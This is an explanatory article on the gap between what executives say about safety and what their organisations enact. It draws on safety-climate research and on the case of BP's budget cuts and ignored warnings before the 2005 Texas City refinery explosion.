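# Espoused and enacted safety commitment among executives in high-hazard industries

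## What espoused and enacted commitment mean

Companies that run mines, refineries, drilling rigs and aircraft factories handle hazards that can kill many people at once, and their chief executives commonly declare that safety comes first. Espoused commitment is what an executive says about the priority of safety, in speeches, policies, testimony and slogans. Enacted commitment is the priority the organisation gives safety in practice, as shown by what it funds, schedules, rewards and reports, and what it allows employees to stop. The two often differ. In *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023) note that poor safety culture, meaning an organisation's shared values and beliefs about safety, played a part in the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

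The distinction began outside safety research. Chris Argyris, who taught organisational behaviour at Yale and then Harvard, and Donald Schön set it out in their 1974 book *Theory in Practice*. According to the preface, excerpted on *M. D. Gall's home page*, the idea grew out of a project to train administrators who would go into schools and reform them. Argyris and Schön suspected that the trainees struggled with new ways of acting less because these were difficult than because theories they already held guided their practice unnoticed.

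A person's espoused theory is the answer they give when asked how they would behave in a situation. The online profile *Chris Argyris* quotes a passage that defines the other kind: "the theory that actually governs his actions is this theory-in-use". In the profile's example, someone rushes out of the office saying that a client has a crisis, but is really leaving to get a break from boring paperwork. The person may half believe in the crisis. Theories-in-use are mostly tacit, like the grammar that speakers follow but could not write down, and Argyris thought that few people know their own.

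ALARA's *Resource papers in action research* distinguishes Argyris and Schön's contrast between two theories from the simpler contrast between what people say and what they do. The distinction matters for safety because a plant that skips inspections only when orders run late is following a rule, even if nobody wrote it down, and an observer who works out the rule can predict the next skipped inspection. Argyris and Schön also explained where such rules come from. People try to keep several "governing variables" within acceptable limits at once, and almost any action affects more than one of them, so a situation can force a trade-off. For a plant manager, the variables might be output, cost, the good opinion of head office and the chance of a fire.

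Argyris and his associates did most of the research on the behavioural models they built around the scheme, so it is more useful as a vocabulary than as a tested law. Still, it can describe an executive who sincerely reports one set of priorities but acts on another. Describing executives only as honest or lying would miss this case.

### Why the difference shows only under conflict

Safety researchers adopted the idea and made its criterion more precise. According to Zohar and Luria's *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (2005), the policies that matter to employees are those that managers put into practice, rather than those they formally declare. Employees face many policies, some of them contradictory, and look for a pattern that shows what really counts. Researchers call the resulting shared perception "safety climate" and measure it with surveys. David Hofmann of the University of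 North Carolina, interviewed in UNC Executive Development's *Closing the Gap*, uses almost the same terms for culture. He says that espoused culture comes down from the top, that enacted culture comes up from what the organisation rewards and supports day to day, and that gaps open in the middle, where the two meet.

Suppose a line that fills drums with solvent has a sensor that should shut off the pump when vapour builds up. The sensor has begun to give false alarms, and the written procedure requires the supervisor to stop the line until a technician has checked it. On a quiet Tuesday, with the week's order already shipped, nearly any supervisor would stop. But the same fault could occur on a Friday afternoon, with the order 300 drums short and the plant manager phoning every hour. Stopping would then take two hours and lead to an unpleasant conversation, while bypassing the sensor would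 probably have no bad consequences.

The Tuesday stop doesn't show how highly a company ranks safety, because a company that ranks it first and one that ranks it fourth would both have stopped. They would act differently only on Friday, when safety competes with other priorities. *A Culture That Cares* (Anna, 2025) similarly observes that managers can easily give safety a high priority when nothing competes with it. Workers learn the company's priorities from the cases where something does. Zohar and Luria argue that if a supervisor clearly and regularly tells workers to disregard certain procedures whenever production falls behind, they will conclude that the company rewards speed over safe conduct.

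Zohar (2016) describes the worker's choice as a comparison of expected utilities, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. When EU(unsafe) exceeds EU(safe), the rational choice is a workaround. On the drum line, keeping it running brings a near-certain reward that evening, while the fire is improbable and the annual performance review is months away. People are also biased toward immediate outcomes over delayed ones and recent outcomes over the long-run average, which is why Zohar and Luria expect a supervisor's daily praise or criticism to influence behaviour more than distant personnel policies do.

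Zohar and Luria argue that safety usually competes with short-term operating goals. They acknowledge the objection, popular with executives, that safety and productivity do not conflict because safe plants run better. That may well be true over a long enough period, but a chief executive who says that safety is good business could still leave supervisors without help when safety conflicts with this week's production target.

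### Personal and process safety

An executive who wants safety also has to distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is the prevention of slips, falls and similar injuries to individuals, and companies usually track it by injury rates. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large releases of energy or toxic material, such as explosions, fires and blowouts. The two require different work. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up under former US Secretary of State James Baker after the Texas City explosion, listed facility design, equipment testing, effective alarms, corrosion and metal fatigue among the concerns of process safety. Precautions against personal injury, such as holding the handrail, do not improve any of these.

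A low injury rate does not show that a company is controlling its major hazards. Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University illustrates this with an analogy that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers passed on to plant workers (AIChE, 2008). Airlines run programmes to prevent back strain among baggage handlers, but no airline imagines that these programmes make its aircraft less likely to crash. Companies in heavy industry more easily mistake injury prevention for control of major hazards. Esso managed major hazards quite poorly at its Longford gas plant in Australia, the site of a catastrophic fire, even though the plant had an impeccable lost-time injury rate (Hopkins, 2009). BP made the same mistake at its American refineries, where the Baker panel found that improving injury rates had created "a false sense of confidence".

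Injury rates are a poor measure of process safety, partly because serious process safety events cause few of the injuries. Among European refiners in 2021, Concawe, their industry association, counted 513 injuries that cost a worker at least a day, of which only 17 (3%) came from the most serious class of process safety event. A refiner with that profile could eliminate such events and barely change its injury rate. Process safety events in European manufacturing also rose by more than 20% that year, while personal safety showed no significant change.

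In *Linking OII and RMP Info Data*, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) tested the connection by matching US government records of injuries and illnesses with records of chemical accidents at 1,086 facilities, most of them industrial plants, from 1996 to 2000. Facilities that had suffered a serious accident (a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage) had injury rates 24% lower than the rest. Differences between industries could explain this, since poultry processors injure many workers but store relatively little that can explode or poison a town, while petrochemical plants injure fewer workers but store much more hazardous material.

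To remove this distortion, the researchers gave each site a hazard score. For every regulated chemical, they divided the largest stock on site by the legal reporting threshold and took the base-2 logarithm, then added up the results, so that each doubling of a stock adds one point. When they compared sites of similar hazard, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and major accidents in either direction. There was weak evidence that sites with very high injury rates, above ten a year per hundred workers, also had more chemical accidents that hurt people. Only 53 facilities had had a serious accident, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. On this evidence, a low injury rate is no reassurance about major accidents, though a very high one might be a warning.

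Catastrophic process accidents are rare, but smaller process safety events are not. Payne and colleagues sorted twelve years of records from an oil and gas company in the Middle East and counted 940 process safety events and 275 personal safety events. The process count was so high because the company logged leaks, spills, equipment failures and near misses as well as disasters. A company can use counts of these smaller events to see how it is managing its major hazards.

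### Five channels from the chief executive to the hazard

Chief executives do not handle the sensor on the drum line themselves. Top managers set policies and procedures, and supervisors turn these into instructions for a particular job on a particular day. Supervisors have some discretion because procedures rarely cover every situation. A supervisor may hear a speech about safety and still not know who will bear the loss of two hours. Mechanisms determine Friday's decision. These are standing arrangements that carry a priority into daily decisions through five channels: money, time, pay, information and authority.

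Spending is the first measurable sign of an executive's priorities. It pays for the spare sensor and the technician on the late shift. Underfunding is hard to notice because a plant can put off maintenance for months and keep running. Hofmann describes how this happens without anyone deciding against safety. Middle managers answer for their budgets and deliveries every quarter, and an accident seems abstract by comparison, so money gradually moves from the safety budget to more pressing needs.

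Time is a separate channel because a funded inspection still needs time when the equipment is not running. That time is the first thing lost to production pressure, the push to keep output or schedule on target. Even safety programmes can take it up. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that head office had sent the refineries so many well-intentioned initiatives that they overloaded the staff, some of whom were already working high rates of overtime.

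Rewards include bonuses and promotions, as well as smaller ones such as praise and better shifts. Zohar's slides suggest that workers silently ask whether a colleague was rewarded for meeting a deadline despite breaking safety rules. Tying bonuses to safety does not necessarily fix this. A bonus for low injury rates rewards personal safety but does nothing about the sensor, and Anna warns that a focus on injury rates can discourage people from reporting injuries.

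Information loses detail as it travels up to executives. Hofmann gives the example of a control room in Houston that monitors a drilling rig 400 miles away. People think about distant work in abstract terms, and in research by Hofmann and a co-author, people who saw a workplace as distant felt less moral obligation about safety there. A month without accidents may also reflect either careful work or luck. If nobody checks which, a shortcut that ends well often enough becomes the accepted way to do the job, which The Chemical Engineer's *Process vs Personal Safety* describes using the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalisation of deviance". Executives need to hear about problems such as a bypassed sensor, which injury counts don't record.

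Authority covers who may stop work and who can overrule them. It includes every employee's right to halt an unsafe job, which Anna recommends writing into a company's safety system. It also includes having someone senior enough to argue against a production target. The Baker panel noted that BP had numerous process safety staff but no designated high-ranking leader for process safety in its refining business.

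The channels support each other, so a company that builds only one may gain very little. Suppose the supervisor on the drum line has a written right to stop. If no technician works on Friday evenings, the schedule has no slack, bonuses depend on the number of drums, and senior managers never learn of a bypass, the other four channels still favour running the pump.

### Three explanations of a gap

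Suppose the supervisor bypasses the sensor in the same month that the chief executive told all staff that no order was worth an injury. The executive may have been insincere, wanting output and saying the words for regulators, investors or a future jury. Or the executive may have meant it but misunderstood the hazard, thinking of falls and cut hands and taking a declining injury rate as proof that the plant was safe. A third possibility is that the executive meant it and understood the hazard, but had built no mechanism for putting safety first at the pump.

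Each of these failings shows up differently in an executive's decisions. An insincere executive who is told about a specific danger and the cost of fixing it finds reasons not to spend the money. One who misunderstands the hazard spends substantial sums on the wrong things. If only the mechanisms are missing, decisions should be good when a problem reaches the executive and bad when it doesn't. Real companies will show a mixture of these failings, and an executive can start with one and develop another.

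Outsiders find it hard to tell espoused from enacted commitment, and sometimes insiders do too. The Baker panel interviewed managers, read company documents and surveyed the workforce. It concluded that BP had not always ensured adequate resources for process safety, but it could not gather enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money to save costs. Under its charter, the panel was also not to assign blame. Executives may misjudge their own commitment because the theories-in-use that Argyris and Schön describe are tacit. An executive whose theory-in-use ranks output first may honestly say that safety comes first.

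One clue is what else the company has managed to build. A firm that can set a cost target for every plant and check it monthly clearly knows how to put a priority into practice. If it has nothing comparable for preventing explosions after ten years, the omission starts to look like a preference. However, a safety mechanism is harder to build, even for someone who wants it, because prevented explosions don't produce a monthly figure as costs do. This weakens the inference, but it becomes much stronger once somebody has told the executive what is missing.

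Dismissing a chief executive who was insincere about safety may help, but if the fault lay in the mechanisms, a successor who cares just as much about safety and builds no more of them than the last one did will leave the drum line as it was.

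## How workers judge what executives really want

Most employees of a large company never discuss safety with its chief executive. They infer what the executive wants from the managers and supervisors they meet, mainly from what those people do when work falls behind schedule. Dov Zohar of the Technion, whose 1980 paper started research on safety climate, has spent decades studying how employees make these judgments.

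The first time a supervisor on the drum line bypasses a sensor on a Friday, the crew learns little, since the supervisor may have had a bad day. A priority is a ranking, and Zohar and Luria argue that isolated decisions cannot reveal one. Workers therefore keep track of several cases, noticing, for example, that the supervisor bypassed the sensor again in March and that a colleague who stopped a pump got the worst shifts in April.

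Each worker sees only a few conflicts between safety and output, and the signs can contradict each other. A plant manager who phones every hour about output may also have paid for new fire doors. Workers talk these signs over until most of them accept the same explanation, which then guides their behaviour. *How is safety climate formed* (He and colleagues, 2019) pooled 136 studies of the sources of safety climate and found that interactions between people at work were the strongest predictor, ahead of leadership.

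Zohar and Luria had tested part of this account in army field units. Soldiers thought safety was a higher priority when their leaders more often chose it over the mission, and they agreed more with one another when their leaders chose more consistently. A leader who always puts the mission first therefore creates a poor safety climate, in which soldiers agree that safety is a low priority.

### Turning perceptions into a score

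Zohar and Luria's questionnaire contains 16 statements about top management and 16 about the worker's direct supervisor. Workers rate each from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). One statement is that top management "is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule", and another is that it corrects hazards quickly even when this is costly. The statements about the supervisor cover moments such as the end of a shift, when everybody wants to go home.

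A worker's score is the average of that worker's marks, and the climate level of a crew or plant is the average of its workers' scores. Crews with the same level can differ in how much their workers agree. Suppose three workers on one crew score 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and three on another score 1, 3 and 5. Both crews have a level of 3.0, but only the first has a shared view. Zohar and Luria measure the spread with the standard deviation, which is 0.1 for the first crew and 2 for the second. They call a climate with a small spread "strong".

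Before researchers treat the average of a group's answers as a measure of its climate, they check that members agree more than they would if they answered at random. The usual index equals 1 for complete agreement, and a common threshold is 0.70. The median plant in Zohar and Luria's study reached 0.84, but the lowest reached only 0.56.

Zohar and Luria also tried to separate what managers say about safety from what they do, a distinction they took from Argyris and Schön. Some of the statements workers rated concerned declarations, such as holding safety-awareness events, and others concerned actions, such as supplying equipment. But the different kinds of statement correlated so highly (above 0.80) that Zohar and Luria combined them into one score. Managers who talk more about safety may also do more about it, or workers who like their managers may rate every statement generously. Either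 way, a climate score alone cannot show that a company's espoused commitment exceeds its enacted commitment.

### How much passes through the supervisor

Zohar and Luria gave the questionnaire to 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized plants that made metal, food, plastic and chemical products. Workers answered anonymously, and 88% took part. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random and recorded the percentage of behaviour that was safe. A senior inspector audited each plant's control of hazards such as noise, fire and toxic substances and scored it from 1 to 10. Neither measure depended on the workers' opinions, which is unusual in this field.

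Plants whose workers rated top management highly also tended to score better in the audit. The correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the ratings account for about 21% of the variance in audit scores. Workers' ratings of their supervisor correlated at 0.38 with the group's observed behaviour.

Zohar and Luria ran three tests of how top management's priorities reach the shop floor, each controlling for how hazardous the plant was. Company-level climate predicted how safely work groups behaved, but the model explained only 5% of the variation. Company-level climate also predicted the climate within each group, and that model explained 16%. When they used both climates to predict behaviour, the model explained 19% of the variation, and company climate no longer had a detectable effect of its own. This suggests that top management influences behaviour through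 supervisors. However, the workers rated both levels in the same sitting, so a good supervisor may also have improved their opinion of top management.

Supervisors keep a lot of discretion. If company climate explains only 16% of the variation in group climate, two crews in the same plant can reasonably disagree about how much safety counts. Among groups whose climate differed from their plant's by at least one standard deviation, 84.2% had a better climate than the plant. Zohar and Luria suggest that top managers tolerate a supervisor who is stricter than company policy more readily than one who is laxer, perhaps only while the strictness costs little.

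Detailed procedures and consistent top managers should narrow the differences between crews in the same plant. Crews varied somewhat less where work was more formalised (a correlation of −0.24) and where workers agreed more about top management (−0.19). Zohar and Luria treat both results as statistically significant, but with only 36 plants, chance could easily produce correlations of that size.

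An experiment gives firmer evidence that supervisors cause some of the effect. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (2014), Zohar and Polachek randomly divided the supervisors at one company into two groups. Seven to nine workers per supervisor described their latest conversation with that supervisor, including how much it emphasised safety and production. Only one group of supervisors then received feedback based on these descriptions, in two individual sessions each. Questionnaires given eight weeks before and eight weeks after the 12-week programme showed that safety climate improved only among crews whose supervisors had received feedback. Those crews' scores on independent audits also improved. Safety behaviour changed in both groups, so that change is harder to attribute to the feedback.

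The feedback encouraged supervisors to discuss safety and production together. If a supervisor spends ten minutes on a late order and then adds "and work safely," the crew has to guess what to do when the two conflict. The supervisor can prevent this by naming the safety rule that the late order might tempt people to break and saying that it still applies.

### When a leader's words and deeds match

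Other researchers ask employees directly whether a leader's words and actions match. Tony Simons of Cornell University named this perceived match "behavioural integrity". A manager who openly puts output first and acts accordingly has high behavioural integrity, so safety researchers focus on whether leaders who say safety matters act accordingly.

In *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care* (2013), Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues surveyed nurses at four hospitals in the American Midwest three times, six months apart, and matched all three surveys for 658 of them. The nurses rated their head nurse on six statements, including that he or she "delivers the consequences he or she describes" on safety. They also completed a checklist of injuries, such as needlesticks and chemical splashes, and recorded how many days of work they had missed for each injury and whether they had reported it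 to the hospital.

Nurses who gave their head nurse a higher integrity score in the first survey tended to have fewer injuries in the third, a year later. The correlation was only −0.19, so the scores accounted for less than 4% of the variation in injuries between nurses. Integrity scores had a correlation of −0.21 with days missed and 0.09 with the share of injuries reported.

Halbesleben and colleagues found that head nurses' integrity was linked to nurses' injuries through compliance and psychological safety. Nurses whose head nurses had higher integrity took fewer shortcuts around safety procedures six months later (a correlation of 0.43 with compliance), and the more compliant nurses had fewer injuries six months after that (−0.37). Psychological safety, which here means feeling able to raise concerns and mistakes with the head nurse, had a weaker relation to later injuries (−0.18) but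 a much stronger one to the share of injuries that nurses reported (0.49).

Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, examined whether a boss who is strict about rules could frighten people out of admitting that they broke one. Among the 54 nursing teams they studied, those whose head nurses' actions matched their words on safety gave safety a higher priority and also felt freer to speak up.

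It is less clear whether low integrity ratings or injuries came first. A nurse who suffers a needlestick may trust the boss's promises less, and injuries in the first survey correlated with integrity ratings in the third at −0.21, about as strongly as integrity correlated with later injuries. Halbesleben and colleagues rejected reverse causation because a statistical model that included it fitted the data badly. They had built that model by adding reverse paths to a simpler one, and it fitted worse than the simpler one did. This is odd, because extra paths normally let a model fit at least as well. The study is better evidence that integrity and injuries are correlated than that one causes the other. It also concerns head nurses, who are far closer to the hazard than chief executives are.

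### From the chief executive to the front line

In *Safety in the C-Suite*, Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016) surveyed 229 members of top management teams, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 front-line employees at 54 organisations in Saskatchewan, Canada. Top managers described the safety climate that the chief executive created among them, supervisors described the safety climate of the organisation, and front-line employees described their supervisors' support for safety and reported their own injuries.

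Where top managers thought the chief executive gave safety a higher priority, supervisors reported a better climate in the organisation and employees reported more support from supervisors. Employees with more supportive supervisors had fewer injuries. Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, conclude that chief executives have direct influence mainly over their inner circle. They warn against the "romance of leadership", the belief that the top leader's charisma decides how an organisation performs.

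*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016), a report for the province's workplace safety programme, gives figures for a larger, overlapping set of 65 organisations. Senior managers' ratings of their chief executive's commitment to safety correlated at 0.63 with employees' ratings of top management, 0.42 with employees' ratings of supervisors, and −0.33 with injuries that made employees miss work. Among 102 organisations, however, nothing in the survey, including the chief executive's commitment, was significantly related to minor injuries.

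According to Tucker's report, top management's support for safety was also strong in organisations that included safety in senior managers' performance reviews, even where the chief executive scored low on ethical leadership. In a smaller sample of about 30 organisations, surveyed twice roughly a year apart, the chief executive's ethical leadership had almost no correlation with lost-time injuries a year later (−0.03). Commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.35, just short of conventional significance, and safety in performance reviews had one of −0.42. In so small a sample, the last two figures are too close to show that reviews matter more than commitment. But the results suggest that executives' general decency does little for safety unless they apply it to safety specifically.

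The organisations had volunteered, and many had signed a public safety charter. When Tucker posted about 1,000 invitations to organisations outside the charter, only 1% responded. The sample probably included few of the companies whose executives cared least about safety, which may have made the correlations smaller than they would be across all employers. The sample also leaned towards work with few catastrophic hazards, as 43% of the 54 organisations were in the public sector, including health care. The largest organisation had 3,085 employees. A multinational oil company has more layers of management, and each can reinterpret the chief executive's priorities before passing them on.

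A study that didn't rely on employees' opinions also found differences between chief executives. Its researchers, writing in Claims Journal (2026), traced where more than 500 heads of large US corporations had lived between the ages of five and 15, and compared government injury data for their firms from 2002 to 2011. Firms whose leaders had grown up amid severe natural disasters had about 24% fewer injuries than comparable firms. The disasters came decades before the injuries, so the study avoids the nursing study's uncertainty about which factor caused the other, although boards may have picked such leaders for firms that were already safer. The same firms were more likely to invest in health and safety programmes and to ease excessive workloads, so if the executives' values caused the difference, they seem to have done so through how their firms used money and time.

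### What the pooled studies find

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), a meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues, found that perceived management commitment was the most robust predictor of injuries among the separate dimensions of safety climate. But injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries, which suggests that workers partly judge their managers by past accidents. Climate also predicted injuries less well when studies counted injuries over longer periods.

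*A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety* (Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues, 2022) covers leadership more broadly and uses far more data, with 194 samples and 104,364 people. Task-oriented leadership, such as setting clear expectations and checking the work, contributed most to safety, followed by attention to relationships. Change-oriented leadership, which includes the inspirational style that researchers had studied most, was not the largest contributor to any of the seven safety outcomes, so the results give little support to executives who hope to improve safety with an inspiring speech.

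Lyubykh and colleagues also found signs of publication bias and common-method variance. Publication bias occurs when studies that find a link are more likely to be published than studies that find none. Common-method variance arises when the same people answer the same kind of questionnaire about both cause and effect. Nurses who are unhappy at work may rate their head nurse poorly and also remember more injuries, so the two answers would correlate even if the head nurse had no influence on the injuries. Tucker and colleagues avoided this problem in the upper links of their chain by asking different groups, but front-line employees supplied both the supervisor ratings and the injury reports in the last link.

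There is still less research on the most senior managers. *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health* (RAND, 2026) summarises a rapid review of studies from 2015 to 2025, in which overconfidence and a focus on short-term results were linked to more injuries. According to the review, researchers do not define "senior management" consistently, and comparative studies across cultures and organisations are needed.

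### Missing injuries and missing disasters

Official injury records would avoid the bias of shared questionnaires, but they omit many injuries. In the three surveys by Halbesleben and colleagues, nurses had reported an average of 60% to 71% of their injuries to the hospital. At one hospital, the nurses who took part counted an average of 1.98 injuries each over six months, while the hospital's records showed 1.33 per nurse.

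Under-reporting can reverse a comparison between workplaces. Suppose one ward has 10 injuries and its nurses trust their boss enough to report nine, while another has 15 and reports eight. The records will make the second ward look safer. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* gives a reason to expect such errors. It found that emotional exhaustion was the strongest predictor of under-reporting, and that exhaustion was more common where senior managers gave workers' psychological health a low priority. Even so, safety climate was the strongest predictor of later injuries in the official records, after allowing for earlier injuries, so the link between climate and injuries does not come entirely from measuring both with the same questionnaire.

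Major accidents are too rare to study well with these methods. At the rate that Elliott and colleagues found in American records, Zohar and Luria's 36 plants would have included one or two sites with a serious chemical accident in five years, far too few to test whether safety climate predicts disasters. A larger sample would not fully solve this, because the questionnaires mostly cover safety in general, and workers can judge only the hazards they know about. A crew might rate top management highly for gloves, training and quick repairs without knowing that a relief valve is untested and corroding. Of the outcomes in these studies, the inspector's audit in the 36 plants comes closest to measuring process safety, since it at least covered the control of fire and toxic hazards.

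## BP's budget cuts before the Texas City explosion

Major accidents are too rare for surveys to explain, but investigators can trace the decisions behind a single one from head office to the plant. They did this after BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The main account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The board, a federal agency, conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, including emails and budget papers that show how BP's cost targets reached the site.

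### How the tower overflowed

On the morning of the accident, operators were restarting a unit that made high-octane ingredients for gasoline. The unit included a 170-foot (52-metre) tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones and normally held about six and a half feet of liquid. The operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out stayed closed. A faulty gauge showed the level below nine feet and falling, but by about 1 p.m. it was actually 158 feet. One alarm had gone off in the early hours, but the backup alarm failed, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level, was too dirty to see through.

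The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, the pressure rose, and three relief valves opened. They emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching emergency releases, which vented into the air through a 113-foot stack. A safer design sends such releases to a flare system, which holds back the liquid and burns the vapour. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack in under two minutes. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near office trailers, some of which stood only 121 feet from the drum. Managers had not cleared the area before the restart.

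The operator at the control board was running three process units alone and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He was sleeping about an hour and a half less than usual each night, and investigators calculated his total sleep debt at 43.5 hours.

### How a 25% target reached the refinery

BP acquired the Texas City refinery by merging with Amoco at the end of 1998. The following year John Browne, BP's chief executive, set out to cut business units' cash costs by at least 25% between 1998 and 2001, and to cut $1.4 billion from refining and marketing worldwide. The head of refining and marketing told refining executives to treat the 25% cut as more a directive than a loose target.

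Each refinery's leader then decided how to make the cut. One refused to make all of it, considering it unsafe after years of earlier reductions. Texas City's managers came close to the full amount, reducing inflation-adjusted fixed costs by 23% in one year. They cut maintenance, inspection and engineering staff, as well as fire drills and safety committee meetings. Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45%. Carolyn Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told a congressional committee that an across-the-board cut was particularly imprudent given the age and condition of plants such as Texas City.

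BP's head office in London had no comparable channel for managing process safety at the refinery. Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice president, but BP broke it up after the merger and left most of its work to individual sites. Head office therefore set the same cost target for every refinery but largely let each one decide what it needed to do to control its major hazards.

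The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced several decisions about the unit that exploded to BP's budget-cutting target. In 1999 BP merged two control board jobs into one, and managers later gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch. An internal review in 2001 recommended a second operator during every startup. Managers did not adopt the recommendation for the section containing the tower, even though an experienced supervisor raised the issue again four months before the explosion.

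Between 1998 and 2004, BP also cut the training budget for its sites in the area from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and the training department's staff from 28 to eight. Computer lessons that mostly tested facts replaced much of the classroom teaching. From 2000, the trainers pressed for simulators on which operators could practise handling abnormal situations, but managers objected to the cost. After the accident, the head of training wrote that the refinery could have bought several simulators for every unit with the money the explosion would cost.

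The clearest case of a decision about money involved the blowdown drum. In early 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a new unit nearby asked whether to make it big enough to serve the older unit as well. A smaller line would save $150,000. The refinery manager told them to build only what BP had already approved and to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". BP had a second chance that summer, when it considered connecting the drum to a flare as part of a project to clean up emissions. The estimated cost of the whole project rose from $6 million to $89 million, and managers cut it back to what was needed to meet the legal limit on benzene waste. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a flare system would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

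### Three years of warnings

BP's staff and consultants repeatedly described the danger. In 2002 a new site director found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and, after consulting London, ordered a study. The study team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, warned of a major accident and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. BP's vice president for refining asked how the site had got into such a state. A follow-up analysis that October attributed its condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending.

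In the same month, the vice president warned refinery leaders that refining was in financial "crisis mode". The manager of the western half of Texas City, which contained the unit that later exploded, passed this on and told supervisors not to compromise safety and not to start any new training courses.

In 2003, auditors reported a "checkbook mentality" at the refinery, meaning that managers spent whatever budget they had instead of asking for enough to deal with the risks they had identified. In 2004, a corroded furnace pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire, and two other accidents killed three workers. Late that year, BP's London headquarters challenged the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by another 25%. The site's leader argued that this was too much and got less than half of the cut restored.

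In January 2005 the Telos Group, a consultancy that had surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" at the site. Employees also said the company rewarded meeting production and budget targets above anything else. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 18 months.

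### What Browne said and what the injury rates seemed to show

In October 2000, after a large fire and two other serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, Browne wrote in the company magazine that BP would learn the lessons, under the headline "Take Action to put Safety First". The 25% cost-cutting target was then in its second year. BP also had an official goal of no accidents and no harm to people.

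Three of BP's senior process safety engineers, one of whom managed process safety at Texas City, published the lessons from Grangemouth in 2004. They wrote that pursuing short-term savings had discouraged staff from asking the right questions until they stopped asking. They also warned that figures such as days away from work are poor indicators of process safety. Yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that many managers, including senior executives, had little awareness of these lessons.

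Executives continued to judge refineries mainly by recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. BP's version of this rate counted each death as one injury, so two deaths at a site with 2,000 workers would have raised it by only 0.1.

BP worked hard to lower its injury rate. In 2004 employees at Texas City recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, under a programme that seldom covered process equipment or management decisions. That July, the site reported its best injury rate ever to the visiting head of refining and marketing, four months after the furnace fire and two months after a contractor died in a fall. Meanwhile, process safety was getting worse, with leaks and other losses of containment rising from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Bonuses took account of injury rates but not of these incidents.

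This misreading affected at least one important decision. According to BP's vice president for health and safety in refining, senior executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

Executives also had figures on process safety. At a meeting of BP's refining leaders in September 2004, a presenter classed Texas City as high risk and stressed that process safety was just as important as personal safety. The refinery had accounted for more than 90% of BP's process safety losses in refining that year. Managers still gave more weight to the injury rate. The Telos consultants suggested that this was because an injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, whereas neglected equipment might not fail until somebody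 else had the job. Nine managers had run the Texas City plant since 1997.

The safety reports that reached Browne, the chief executive, also left out bad news. Refinery leaders were supposed to report to him on safety every year, but in practice their reports went to staff who combined them with those of other refineries. In their report to Browne for 2004, managers in refining and marketing described "real advancements" in safety and did not mention Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths.

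### What the Baker Panel concluded

BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, known as the Baker panel, because the Chemical Safety Board urged it to in August 2005, while the board's own investigation was still under way. The panel's 11 members included a union safety official and a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Members visited all five of BP's American refineries and held public meetings in nearby towns. Technical consultants reviewed process safety at each refinery, and the panel met other companies to learn how they managed process safety. It judged BP against excellent practice, a more demanding standard than the law.

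The panel found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious process risks at every refinery, not just Texas City. Auditors had reported some of the same faults more than once, which suggested that BP was not correcting their causes. But Cherry Point, in Washington State, had a very open and trusting environment, while Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. All of them answered to the same chief executive, so local managers had some influence of their own.

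The panel judged that BP's executives apparently believed they were managing process safety. It described "a substantial gulf" between how well BP's systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. One reason was that BP merged its safety data at each level of management, so the data that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer distinguished individual refineries. The panel left open whether executives had lacked information about particular refineries or had failed to act on it. For Texas City, documents in the Chemical Safety Board's report suggest that the answer differed between executives. The head of refining and marketing visited the site and later watched a presentation with photographs of the workers who had died there. Browne received a summary that omitted them.

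Browne was well known for his leadership on climate change, and the panel concluded that BP's refineries would probably have been safer if he had shown comparable leadership on process safety. This was an informed opinion that the panel could not test. Still, his record on climate change weakens a possible defence that the head of such a large company could not have made its managers take up a new priority.

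### BP's response

BP accepted that it could have prevented the accident. It voluntarily gave the Chemical Safety Board documents and interviews. It also promised to remove every blowdown stack that handled flammable material at its American refineries and to move trailers away from hazardous areas. BP paid a $21 million fine for 301 violations, then the largest fine in the history of OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator.

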